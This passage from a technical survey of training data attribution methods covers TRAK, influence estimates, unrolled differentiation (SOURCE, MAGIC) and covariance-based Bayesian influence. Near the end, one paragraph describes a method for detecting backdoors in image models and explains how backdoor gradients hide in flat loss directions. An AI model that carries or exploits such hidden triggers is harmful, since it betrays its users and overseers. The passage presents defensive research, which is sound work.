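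It also shows how much depends on the frozen layers. The pixels barely changed, but the features moved about as far as the average distance between an image and the centre of its class. If the whole network were being trained, the altered image would also change the layers that compute the features, and a last-layer estimate leaves out this effect.

Ignoring the earlier layers matters most when all the layers were trained on the same data. A last-layer estimate then approximates the effect of removing an example from the final layer's training data only, with features that were still trained on that example.

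Researchers also disagree about which layers to use for language classifiers. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) recommends the first layer, arguing that later layers exaggerate influence because opposing gradients largely cancel out in their weights. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) finds that cancellation is an unreliable guide for choosing layers and proves by counterexample that including weights with high cancellation can improve an estimate.

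### Gradients as features

To cover the whole network, researchers linearise it, replacing its output with a tangent at the trained parameters θ̃:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ̃) + ∇f(x, θ̃)ᵀ(θ − θ̃)

The gradient ∇f(x, θ̃) now serves as the feature vector of a logistic regression, with one feature per network parameter. Any loss that is convex in the outputs becomes convex in θ. Unlike the last-layer model, this one includes changes to the early layers, but only to first order, because it treats the gradients as fixed.

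The dot product of the gradients for two inputs measures how much a small training step on one changes the output on the other. The dot products for all pairs of inputs form the neural tangent kernel. In a very wide network, each weight has to move only a tiny distance to fit the data, so the kernel stays almost constant during training. In the limit of infinite width, training with squared loss gives the same predictions as a linear regression on the gradients at initialisation.

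Zhang and Zhang (2021) used this limit to study influence in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*. They train only the first layer of a two-layer network, with a penalty of strength λ on the distance from the initial weights. They prove that if the network is wide enough, the effect of removing a training example is, with high probability, arbitrarily close to the effect in the kernel model.

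With the desired accuracy and λ held fixed, the width the proof requires grows like the tenth power of the number of examples. For the 5,000 images in the experiments, that is about 10³⁷ units, ignoring constants. The networks tested had only 10,000 to 80,000 units, and the kernel model still predicted the results of leave-one-out retraining well.

| Images | Width | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
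| MNIST, 7s and 9s | 10,000 | 0.977 | 0.934 |
| MNIST, 7s and 9s | 80,000 | 0.996 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10, cars and planes | 10,000 | 0.968 | 0.858 |
| CIFAR-10, cars and planes | 80,000 | 0.996 | 0.961 |

These predictions don't come from the influence formula. In the kernel model, the exact result of leaving out one example has a closed form, so Zhang and Zhang could skip the linear extrapolation. When they analysed the usual formula in the same model, they found that its relative error is at least

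λ_min / (λ_min + λ)

apart from a small term, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix for the training data. If λ_min is 1, the formula misses at least 6% of the effect when λ is 16, and at least 94% when λ is 1/16.

The cause is leverage, as in logistic regressions with too many parameters. A weakly penalised network fits each training example almost perfectly, so the example's gradient is close to zero and the formula predicts that removing the example will have almost no effect. But a network trained without the example might predict it badly. Zhang and Zhang also found larger errors for images in sparse regions of the data, where few similar images could make up for the missing one.

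Linearising the network removes the non-convexity, but the influence formula can still fail. This helps explain why weight decay improved the estimates in many experiments on ordinary networks.

The theorem covers only two-layer networks with squared loss, and Zhang and Zhang leave deep networks to future work. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) studies a simplified form of the attention layers in language models and concludes that it cannot reach the kernel regime at any practical width.

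### How TRAK works

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, applied the linearised model to ordinary networks of realistic size. Their method, Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel, takes the gradients after training instead of at initialisation. It has six steps:

1. Choose an output that turns the classifier into a logistic regression. If p is the probability of the correct class, the output is f = log(p/(1 − p)). The usual loss, −log p, is then equal to log(1 + e^(−f)), which is the logistic loss. For p = 0.9, f is about 2.20 and both expressions give 0.105. This works for any number of classes.
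2. Replace f with its tangent at θ̃. Training becomes a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients of f.
3. Shorten each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. This turns millions of entries into a few thousand and roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. Let φᵢ be the shortened gradient of training example i, and Φ the matrix that has these gradients as its rows.
4. Estimate the effect of example i on the output for a test example z with a simplified Newton step:

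   score = φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)

5. Repeat this for several networks, each trained on a random part of the data, and average the results.
6. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, setting the smallest ones to zero.

A positive score means that the example raises the probability of the correct class, so the sign agrees with that of the influence estimate.

The full Newton step for logistic regression also weights each example's curvature by pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and divides by one minus the leverage. Park and colleagues dropped both terms because of test results on two classes of CIFAR-10. Adding the leverage correction left the score at 0.499, and adding the curvature weights lowered it to 0.403. Without the inverse matrix, the score fell to 0.056.

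The random projection may explain why leverage made no difference. The leverages add up to at most the number of dimensions, 2,000 in this test, so they are much smaller on average than in a regression on all the parameters. The harm from the curvature weights is harder to explain, since the exact formula for the logistic regression that TRAK is supposed to solve includes them.

For a single network, TRAK is close to an ordinary influence estimate. Park and colleagues note that using the Gauss-Newton Hessian in the influence formula gives the same estimator. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) finds only superficial differences between TRAK and an influence estimate based on the Fisher information matrix, which is closely related to the Gauss-Newton Hessian.

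### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues also introduced the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between a method's summed estimates and the outputs of networks retrained on random subsets of the data. It has since become a common standard for comparing methods. They used 100 subsets, each with half the data, and averaged the outputs of five networks trained on each subset. They then averaged the scores over 2,000 test examples.

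Training on subsets largely avoids the noise that hides the effect of a single example, because removing half the data changes the outputs much more than removing one example does. But it measures something different from leave-one-out retraining, since a method can do well by predicting the combined effect of thousands of removals even if many of its scores for individual examples are poor. The test also relies on the effects of removals adding up, which isn't exactly true even in logistic regression.

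The table gives the 2023 results, with the number of trained networks in parentheses for TRAK and datamodels.

| Data and model | TRAK | TracIn | Influence estimates | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 0.271 (20) | 0.056 | 0.037 | 0.199 (5,000) |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.416 (10) | 0.077 | 0.114 | 0.344 (20,000) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.188 (100) | 0.008 | 0.037 | 0.145 (30,000) |

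QNLI is a set of questions paired with sentences that may or may not contain the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that datamodels come from retraining a network on many random subsets of the training data, then fitting a linear regression that predicts the output from which examples were present. With enough retrained networks, datamodels can outperform TRAK.

TRAK scored far higher than the earlier gradient-based methods, partly because it averaged over many networks. The influence estimates for CIFAR-10 and QNLI each used one network. On the two-class version of CIFAR-10, TRAK scored roughly 0.5 with 100 networks and 0.096 with one, which was still higher than every earlier gradient-based method in the comparison. Wang and colleagues later got scores around 0.5 from single networks by using better inverse-Hessian-vector products, although mostly on different tasks.

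Two methods can have similar linear datamodeling scores and still give different explanations. On CIFAR-10, the Spearman correlation between the individual scores from TRAK and from datamodels was only 0.26, even with 100 networks. For TracIn and influence estimates it was 0.03 or less.

### Certified intervals

If the surrogate is convex, it should be possible to prove bounds on the error in its influence estimates. Li, Li and Chen (2025) derive such bounds for convex models in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, then adapt them to TRAK.

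Wasserstein distance measures a change to the training data as the average distance that examples have to move to turn one dataset into the other. For a convex model, one can compute an interval around each influence estimate that covers the estimate's value for every dataset within a distance ε of the training data. Removing one of n examples moves the data by at most 1/n times the largest distance between any two examples. If ε is at least as large as this bound, and small enough for terms in ε² to be negligible, the interval also contains the true leave-one-out effect.

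The response function shows why this works. As an example's weight falls from full to zero, the test loss changes at a rate given by the influence estimate at the current weight. The total change, scaled by n, must therefore equal the estimate at some weight in between, and the interval covers all of those weights. The proof requires bounded third derivatives and a Hessian with positive eigenvalues. Li and colleagues don't report a numerical test of the convex result.

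They argue that the result doesn't extend to deep networks directly, because a small change in the data can make training converge to a different minimum. They therefore certify TRAK scores, which depend only on gradients at fixed parameters. Their first attempt failed because the scores are extremely sensitive in directions where the features hardly vary. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix was about 271,000 times the smallest. The intervals were too wide to certify the order of any pair of scores.

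Li and colleagues then measured distance relative to how much the features vary in each direction, which they call the natural metric. This lowered the limit on sensitivity by a factor of 76 and let them certify 68.7% of the pairs. The percentage is higher than before partly because the guarantee covers a different set of changes. In the natural metric, a shift in a direction with little variation counts as a long distance, so the same ε allows much smaller shifts in the directions that had made the scores unstable.

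In this experiment, Li and colleagues took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its final layer, which has 5,130 parameters. This is logistic regression on fixed features, so the experiment doesn't test whether the certificates are useful when the features change. The certificates also concern only the stability of TRAK scores, not their agreement with the results of retraining.

Li and colleagues separately checked the scores against retraining. For a two-layer network on MNIST, removing the highest-ranked training images raised the test loss 2.1 times as fast as removing random ones. On CIFAR-10, removing the highest-ranked images didn't consistently lower accuracy. They suggest that many of these images were outliers, hard cases or mislabelled examples.

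Searching for wrong labels by leverage, a by-product of the theory, worked better. The certified limit grows with an example's leverage. After 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels were corrupted, the fifth of the images with the highest leverage contained 94.1% of the corrupted ones. However, the implementation uses the gradient of the loss as the feature, and this gradient is large for any image that the model gets wrong, so sorting by loss might have found many of the same labels.

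### From the surrogate to the network

A proof about the linearised model applies to the network only while the gradients stay close to their values at θ̃. For the proof to cover retraining from scratch, the gradients at the retrained parameters must also be close to those values. No theorem guarantees this for ordinary deep networks, and Rubinstein and Hopkins describe TRAK's reduction to a convex problem as heuristic.

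Linearisation can also hide problems with the trained parameters. The surrogate's loss has the same gradient at θ̃ as the network's, so if that gradient is zero, θ̃ is a global minimum of the surrogate's loss even if it is a saddle point of the network's. In the earlier model that predicts the product of two weights, both gradient features are zero at the saddle (0, 0), so the surrogate always predicts 0, while a tiny change to the weights lets the real model fit the data.

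Convexity alone does not ensure that the surrogate has a minimum. With more parameters than examples, the gradients are often linearly independent, which makes the data separable and leaves the logistic loss without a minimum. TRAK's formula requires only that ΦᵀΦ be invertible, which the random projection usually ensures, but the regression from which the formula is derived may still have no solution.

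There is good evidence that linearisation holds when the parameters move only a little. Bae and colleagues found very small linearisation errors in most networks, but they measured them against the PBRF, which stays close to the trained model by design.

The evidence about retraining from scratch is indirect. Park and colleagues ran TRAK on CIFAR-10 networks trained for different numbers of epochs. The linear datamodeling score rose from 0.100 after one epoch to 0.204 after five and 0.308 after 25. This fits their view that features change quickly at first and then settle, and that TRAK describes only the later stage. They don't know how much of the remaining error comes from the early stage.

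They also compared using full gradients with using features from the layer before the output, which amounts to a last-layer estimate. Both versions averaged over 100 networks.

| Data | Full gradients | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 0.516 | 0.198 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.413 | 0.120 |
| QNLI | 0.589 | 0.195 |

Full gradients therefore capture much that a last-layer estimate misses, presumably including some of an example's effect on the features. Besides linearisation, possible causes of the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1 include noise in the retrained outputs and non-additive effects of training examples.

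Removing the examples that TRAK ranks highest is a more direct test. Park and colleagues trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, and picked 100 image-caption pairs. For each pair, they removed the 400 training examples with the highest scores, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained from scratch ten times. The cosine similarity between the image and its caption fell by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 most similar examples lowered it by only 0.11, and removing those that TracIn ranked highest had no significant effect. TRAK can find examples whose removal changes the retrained model, but this doesn't show that it predicts how large the change will be.

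*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), a theoretical analysis, similarly finds that TRAK's approximations introduce large errors but that its scores still separate high-influence examples from low-influence ones. The paper's treatment of models with more parameters than examples is only preliminary.

### What averaging over models changes

An influence estimate describes one trained network. TRAK instead averages over networks trained on random subsets of the data with different random seeds, so it estimates a training example's average effect on the output. This average describes the training procedure, which makes it useful for choosing data for future training runs. It may not hold for a particular network whose mistake someone is investigating.

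Training on subsets changes an example's measured effect further when the data contain duplicates. Suppose an image appears twice in the training data and one copy is enough for its full effect. Removing one copy from the full data then changes nothing. But adding one copy to a random half of the data has half the full effect on average, because the other copy is missing about half the time. Park and colleagues chose subsets partly to handle duplicates. The resulting score is more useful for finding relevant examples, but it is not a better estimate of the effect of leave-one-out retraining on the full data.

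The gain from averaging also shows how much the estimates vary between networks. Suppose each network's estimate is the sum of a part that all networks share and an independent part. The independent part must then have more than 30 times the variance of the shared part for the score to rise from 0.096 with one network to about 0.5 with 100.

The order of averaging also matters. When Park and colleagues averaged the kernels of their two-class CIFAR-10 networks and then computed a single set of attribution scores, the linear datamodeling score was 0.120. It was 0.499 when they computed attribution scores for each network and then averaged them. They conclude that an ensemble of linearised models describes the network better than any single kernel does. This suggests that one linearisation, at one set of trained parameters, cannot represent every network that retraining might produce.

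But much of the variation that averaging removes seems to occur within a single run, as the gradients change from one checkpoint to the next. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, 100 checkpoints from only five runs scored 0.329, nearly as high as the 0.355 from 100 separate runs.

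## Differentiating through the training run, 2024 to 2026

The influence formula gives the rate at which a minimum moves as a training example's weight decreases. Unrolled differentiation instead treats the training run as one long calculation and differentiates the final parameters, through every training step, with respect to the example's weight. This works wherever the run stops, so the method needs neither a unique minimum nor convergence.

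Call the derivative after t steps the response, rₜ. It follows the recursion that Schioppa and colleagues used to check TracIn:

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηₜHₜ) rₜ + ηₜgₜ, starting from r₀ = 0

When training uses batches, Hₜ is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch. If z is one of the B examples in the batch, gₜ is the gradient of the loss on z times n/B, and otherwise gₜ is zero. The predicted change in test loss is 1/n times the dot product of the test gradient and the final response, and the calculation doesn't use an inverse Hessian.

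### Three steps on a quadratic loss

The toy model has the training values 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20, a minimum at 8 and a Hessian of 1. Suppose training starts at θ = 0 and uses all five values in every step, with a learning rate of 0.5. Each step halves both the distance to 8 and the existing response to removing the 20. The table shows how that response develops during training.

| Step | θ before the step | Gradient of the 20 | Response after the step |
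|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −20 | ½ · 0 + ½ · (−20) = −10 |
| 2 | 4 | −16 | ½ · (−10) + ½ · (−16) = −13 |
| 3 | 6 | −14 | ½ · (−13) + ½ · (−14) = −13.5 |

After ten steps the response is −12.07, and it converges to −12, which is the gradient of the 20 at the minimum divided by the curvature, as in the classical formula. The early gradients stop mattering because every later step halves their contribution.

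Now suppose training stops after the third step, at θ = 7. The next table compares two estimates of the change in θ with the change found by repeating the same three steps without one value.

| Value removed | Three steps without it | Unrolled estimate | Influence estimate at θ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| 8 | −0.73 | −0.60 | −0.2 |
| 20 | −3.08 | −2.70 | −2.6 |

The influence estimate for the 8 is small because its gradient at θ = 7 is small. But the 8 had a large effect on θ at the first step, when θ was 0, and three steps are too few to remove that effect. The unrolled estimate includes it. The remaining errors in the unrolled estimate come from extrapolating linearly to the removal of a fifth of the data, and they would shrink with a larger dataset.

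### Forwards and backwards

The calculation can run forwards or backwards through training. The forward version updates a response vector as training proceeds. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that its memory use does not grow with the length of the run, but each additional example or group needs its own response vector.

The backward calculation starts from the test gradient at the end of the run and finds how sensitive the test loss is to the parameters at each earlier step. For a test value of 4 in the toy run, the gradient at θ = 7 is 3, and each step back halves it, to 1.5 and then 0.75. A training value's contribution at a step is the learning rate divided by n, times this sensitivity, times the value's gradient at that step. For the training value 20, the contributions are −4.2, −2.4 and −1.5, starting from the last step, which add up to −8.1. The forward calculation gives the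 same number, 3 × (−13.5)/5. The same three sensitivities apply to the other four training values, so one backward pass scores the whole training set for one test example.

The backward pass needs the parameters from every training step in reverse order, which takes a lot of storage. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, the largest network anyone had unrolled exactly by 2024 had about 300,000 parameters. For larger networks, researchers had considered differentiating through only the last epoch, which ignores an example's effect in earlier epochs.

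### SOURCE replaces the steps with segments

The same 2024 paper introduced SOURCE, an approximation that needs only a few saved checkpoints. It estimates the average response over random choices of batches, as follows:

1. Divide the run into segments. Most of the experiments used three, with six checkpoints in all.
2. Average the Hessian and the gradient of z over the checkpoints in each segment, and treat both as constant within it.
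3. Calculate the response that a segment of K steps builds up, (I − exp(−ηKH)) H⁻¹g.
4. Multiply it by exp(−ηKH) for each later segment, using that segment's own values. This factor is the share of the response that survives further training.
5. Add up the results for all segments, then multiply by the test gradient and 1/n.

The formula in step 3 acts on each direction of curvature separately. The table compares its value per unit of gradient with the damped and undamped inverses, for a segment of 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1.

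| Curvature | SOURCE, one segment | Damped inverse, λ = 0.1 | Undamped inverse | Share surviving another such segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 10 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 100 | 90% |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | none | 100% |

With a single segment, SOURCE is close to a damped influence estimate, and the length of the run determines the damping. A singular Hessian is not a problem, because a finite run can move the parameters only a limited distance in a flat direction.

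The last column matters for networks that train on one dataset and then on another. An influence estimate can't separate the two stages and assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both datasets. SOURCE computes the response to a first-stage example, then reduces it by the amount that second-stage training removes.

In tests on regression, image and text tasks, with networks of up to 120 million parameters, SOURCE had higher linear datamodeling scores than TRAK, TracIn and EK-FAC influence estimates when each method used one training run. When the methods averaged over ten runs, SOURCE scored highest on every task except CIFAR-10. But all the methods scored much lower when predicting the effect of removing a single example.

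SOURCE's advantage was clearest where the influence formula's assumptions fail most obviously. In one test, the networks trained for only three epochs on data with corrupted labels or target values. SOURCE did best, and influence estimates did worse than TracIn, although they had done better than TracIn on networks trained close to convergence. SOURCE also did better than influence estimates for linear models that had not converged. The usual losses are convex for linear models, so stopping early is enough by itself to make the formula inaccurate.

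SOURCE treats successive steps as statistically independent, although each starts where the previous one ended. It also approximates the curvature with EK-FAC, which has no negative eigenvalues, so SOURCE leaves out how small changes grow in directions of negative curvature.

### MAGIC computes the exact derivative

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the derivative without these approximations. They also change the question. If training is random, the expected squared error of any estimate splits into two parts:

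(estimate − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome between runs

No estimate based on the data alone can reduce the second part. Ilyas and Engstrom remove it by fixing the initial parameters and the batch order, so the outcome depends only on the weights of the training examples. They call this single-model attribution because it estimates how one particular model would have turned out with different data.

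The method uses an existing algorithm, REPLAY, to backpropagate through the training run, including the optimiser's internal state. For a run of T steps, REPLAY holds only on the order of log T states in memory and carries out about T + T log T training steps in total.

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data and retrained with the same initial parameters and batch order. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images removed, the average Spearman correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, against about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, whereas those of TRAK and EK-FAC were off by at least an order of magnitude.

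The correlation fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%. They attribute this to the curvature of the response function, which limits every linear estimate, including those for convex models.

MAGIC can succeed where the closed formula fails because it requires no assumption about where training ended. The formula estimates the result of retraining from the gradients and curvature at the final parameters alone, while MAGIC uses those at every point in the training run. Retraining starts from the same initial parameters and uses the same batches, so the only error, apart from rounding, comes from the linear extrapolation.

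The comparison puts the other methods at a disadvantage that the scores don't show. TRAK was designed to estimate an average over many runs, but the single-model test measures how well a method predicts the response of one run. A method could predict the average well and still score poorly on this test.

For each test example, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. On CIFAR-10, one test example took MAGIC 15 minutes on one processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But their computation stays roughly constant as test examples are added, while MAGIC's grows in proportion, so all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take MAGIC more than 100 days on the same processor. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) studies how to estimate the influences of all training examples on many test examples with limited computation.

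### What a fixed run leaves out

A single-model estimate predicts the result of repeating a training run with the same initial weights and the same batches, but with one example removed. It may not predict the result of training a new model without that example. K and Søgaard found that leave-one-out effects were almost uncorrelated between networks with different initial weights, so a near-perfect estimate for one run can be a poor prediction for the next.

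Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging single-model estimates over many random seeds gives an estimate of the average effect, but each seed requires its own training run and backward passes. The method also requires repeating the original training exactly, which is impossible with only the final weights.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) identifies another restriction. Methods that follow a particular training run assume that removing an example changes the parameters but not the data that arrive later. That assumption fails when a system's own behaviour helps produce the data it learns from.

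### When the derivative is a poor guide

An exact derivative is useful only if the outcome changes smoothly with the data. Ilyas and Engstrom require that a small change in the weights given to training examples changes the derivative only a little. If doubling a small change in an example's weight doesn't roughly double the effect, no linear estimate can work. They acknowledge that many standard training procedures fail this requirement and that finding a smooth variant can take work.

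For the language models, they altered Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. The derivative of that division grows without limit as the average approaches zero, so they added a small positive constant under the root.

A simpler workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the initialisation. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that networks are most sensitive to small changes at the very start of training. However, the estimates then omit the data's influence on those first steps. The ResNet run had only 600 steps, so the workaround would leave much of its training unexplained.

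*MathaMAGICal* (2026) finds that the validity of MAGIC's estimates depends on the training recipe. It also reports that a running quantity in the backward pass overflows over a full run because it is carried through all the steps without rescaling. Steady growth of 5% per step, the rate for a curvature of −0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, would exceed the largest 32-bit floating-point number after about 1,800 steps. Rescaling would prevent the overflow, but if the derivative really is that large, it is of little use for predicting the effect of removing an example.

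*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) studies a related method for AdamW, a variant of Adam. The method's estimates became more accurate as the learning rate fell and as fewer training steps remained after the one under study. The recursion gives reason to expect both trends, because a lower learning rate keeps each factor I − ηH closer to the identity, and a shorter remaining run multiplies fewer of these factors.

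Exact unrolling therefore requires a condition on the training path instead of conditions on the minimum. Short fine-tuning runs that start from a pretrained model and use a smooth optimiser are good candidates for meeting this condition, but long runs from random weights at high learning rates are much less certain to meet it.

### Predicting a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues keep the randomness that MAGIC removes. Training with different initial weights and batches yields a distribution of models, and they try to predict how that distribution changes when an example is removed from the training data. They call this distributional training data attribution. An example's influence can be measured by the change in the average outcome, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions.

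To make such a prediction without retraining, they train several networks on all the data with different seeds and add 1/n times the response to each network's parameters. They treat the shifted networks as samples from the distribution of networks trained without the example.

They first tested this on UCI Concrete, a dataset for predicting the strength of concrete, using a network with three hidden layers of 128 units. They removed a subset of the data and computed the response with exact unrolled differentiation. The predicted distribution was closer than the original to that of networks retrained on the remaining data, both in mean and in Wasserstein distance.

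A direct test of leave-one-out prediction also used the same kind of network. For individual networks, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero. For outputs averaged over hundreds of seeds, the correlation between the predicted and actual means approached 0.9, even though the original and retrained networks used independent seeds. So, at least for a network of about 34,000 parameters, leave-one-out prediction can be accurate without a fixed seed, provided there are enough runs to average out the noise.

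For MNIST, the researchers used influence estimates instead of unrolling to look for training images whose removal would change the variance of an output but barely change its mean. Retraining without these images reduced the variance as predicted. Looking only at effects on the mean would have missed them. When the researchers ranked random subsets of the data by their effect on the mean and by their effect on the variance, the top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by 11% on MNIST and 8% on Concrete, about what chance would produce.

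Influence estimates did not capture how removing these subsets changed the variance; only exact unrolled differentiation did. The MNIST demonstration is therefore evidence that influence estimates can find some images with a large effect on the variance, but they may not rank the rest correctly.

Predicting a distribution also requires estimates of the right size, and EK-FAC estimates were often off by a large factor. Mlodozeniec and colleagues corrected this without retraining. They multiplied some training gradients by the true Hessian, applied EK-FAC's approximate inverse, and found the scaling factor that best restored the original gradients.

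### Influence estimates as the limit of a long run

The toy calculation converged to the classical formula because its loss is quadratic. As the convergence theorem of Mlodozeniec and colleagues shows, convexity isn't necessary for this. The general limit is

H⁺∇L(z, θ*) + a component in the flat directions

where θ* is the local minimum that training approaches and H⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the Hessian.

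The proof replaces the small random steps with a smooth path, along which the response r changes at the rate g − Hr, where g is the gradient of z and H is the curvature matrix. In a curved direction, the response moves towards the gradient divided by the curvature. In a flat direction, Hr is zero, so the response would grow forever if the gradient had a component there. The theorem rules that case out. Any response that built up in flat directions earlier in the run can still remain, and because it depends on the path, no formula based on the final parameters can recover it.

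For logistic regression and other generalised linear models, the flat component is zero throughout training, because moving in a direction that changes none of the training predictions doesn't change the loss on any training example. The pseudo-inverse formula is then the exact limit.

How much this justifies influence estimates for real networks depends on the theorem's six assumptions.

| Assumption | Realistic training |
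|---|---|
| The Hessian and the gradient of z are bounded and change at a limited rate | Plausible for smooth networks with bounded weights, but false at the corners of ReLU networks |
| The learning rates have an infinite sum, but their squares have a finite one | A constant rate breaks the second part, and every real run is finite |
| The parameters and the response stay bounded | Can fail without weight decay, since fitting separable data makes the weights grow |
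| At every local minimum, z has no slope in the flat directions | True for flat directions due to symmetries of the network, uncertain for others |
| The nonzero eigenvalues at the minima stay above some positive number | Doubtful, since eigenvalues cluster near zero without a clear gap |
| Near the minima, an idealised descent with tiny steps converges uniformly and fast enough | Unknown for large networks |

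Mlodozeniec and colleagues call the last assumption the most technically meaningful and stress that all of this is much weaker than strong convexity.

Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026) made some progress on proving convergence instead of assuming it. In *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent for learning linear neural networks*, they study networks with several layers but no nonlinear functions between them, which have a non-convex loss. They prove that with squared loss and a penalty, the parameters stay bounded and converge to the set of critical points with probability one. However, critical points include saddles, where Mlodozeniec and colleagues expect the response to diverge, and the result doesn't cover the response.

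The fifth assumption has the most direct practical consequence. The undamped formula assumes that the response reaches its limit, but in nearly flat directions the response approaches that limit so slowly that a finite run covers only part of the distance.

The exact derivative and the influence formula should agree once training has converged, but the results for MAGIC suggest that ordinary runs can stop far from that point. On CIFAR-10, the exact derivative predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly, and EK-FAC estimates did not. EK-FAC's rough approximation of the curvature explains some of the gap, but the network had also trained for only 12 epochs.

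### The Boltzmann argument

Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a second justification, which assumes that trained parameters follow a Boltzmann distribution and doesn't track the training steps. The probability of θ is proportional to exp(−βJ(θ)), where β is an inverse temperature. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the global minima of the training loss. Removing weight ε from z changes J to J − εL(z, θ), which changes the distribution.

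They ask which small shift of the parameters best turns the old distribution into the new one, and measure the mismatch between the two distributions by their Kullback-Leibler divergence divided by β. In the limit of large β and for small enough ε, no smooth shift does better than one that equals the pseudo-inverse formula at the global minima.

This result needs no convexity either, but it requires the loss on z to be the same at every global minimum. The model that predicts the product of two weights meets this condition because all its minima make the same prediction. Under weight decay, many networks with more parameters than examples probably don't meet it, because their global minima can differ in the loss on individual examples. Suppose two separate minima have the same training loss, and z has a higher loss at the first. Removing z then gives the first a slightly lower training loss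 than the second. At a low enough temperature, nearly all the probability moves to the first, and a small shift of each network's parameters can't describe that jump.

The Boltzmann distribution is also only a model of training. It is the limiting distribution of Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise of a particular size. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent resembles this, but its noise comes from the choice of batches, and training usually stops long before the parameters could explore all the global minima.

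### Covariances in place of the inverse Hessian

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, use a similar distribution to avoid the Hessian. They draw parameters at random near the trained model and record the losses on z and on the test example for each draw. To first order, removing z changes the average test loss by the covariance of the two losses. If the losses tend to rise and fall together, z helps with the test example.

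For a distribution of the form exp(−total loss), this relationship holds exactly for the derivative, even when the Hessian has no inverse. Kreer and colleagues add a penalty (γ/2)‖θ − θ̃‖² to keep the draws near the trained parameters θ̃. When the distribution is approximately normal, the leading term of the covariance is the damped influence estimate, with γ as the damping term.

The covariance can be worked out by hand in the toy model. With all five values and no penalty, θ follows a normal distribution with mean 8 and variance 1/5, and the covariance between the losses on the training value 20 and the test value 4 is −9.58. The influence estimate was −9.6, and the actual change in test loss was −7.5. The covariance differs slightly from the influence estimate because of the curvature of the individual losses.

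Kreer and colleagues describe their method as a higher-order generalisation of the influence estimate. It is higher-order in how it treats the loss around θ̃, but the covariance is still a first derivative with respect to the weight of z. So it doesn't correct the error from extrapolating from a small change of weight to full removal, which accounts for nearly all the error in the toy example.

The covariance method samples parameters using gradient descent that adds random noise at each step and pulls the parameters back towards θ̃. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, its estimates predicted the results of retraining on random subsets about as well as EK-FAC did, slightly better on small datasets and slightly worse on large ones. Both methods did better than TRAK and plain gradient products. EK-FAC was about five times faster on this network, which has about two million parameters. On the largest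 language models tested, the covariance method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC for a small set of queries, because it doesn't need to fit the curvature first. On Pythia-14M, a small language model, it predicted the results of fine-tuning less well than EK-FAC did.

Kreer and colleagues attribute that weaker result to the difficulty of sampling. The usual guarantees for their sampler may not hold for a network with a singular Hessian, so more draws don't necessarily remove the error. The temperature and the strength of the pull towards θ̃ also help define the distribution, and no theory yet explains how to choose them. As with the PBRF, each choice gives a slightly different target. The identity is exact for that target, but it predicts retraining only as far as retrained networks resemble draws from the chosen distribution. The CIFAR-10 scores are so far the best evidence of that resemblance.

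Some applications don't depend on that resemblance. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) use the same sampling to detect backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model produce an attacker's chosen output. They measure how strongly the loss on a new input correlates with the losses on trusted examples as the parameters vary, and flag inputs with weak correlations. On a benchmark for image models, the method's average defence score was 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method.

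Their explanation uses the damped influence formula. A backdoor must leave normal predictions intact, so they argue that its gradients lie mostly in directions where the loss on trusted examples is flat, while the gradients of normal inputs lie mostly in steep directions. The two kinds of gradient then overlap little, so the losses on backdoored and normal inputs vary almost independently. The detector relies only on this difference in correlation, so it can work even if the covariances poorly predict the effects of retraining.

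## Tests on language models, 2023 to 2026

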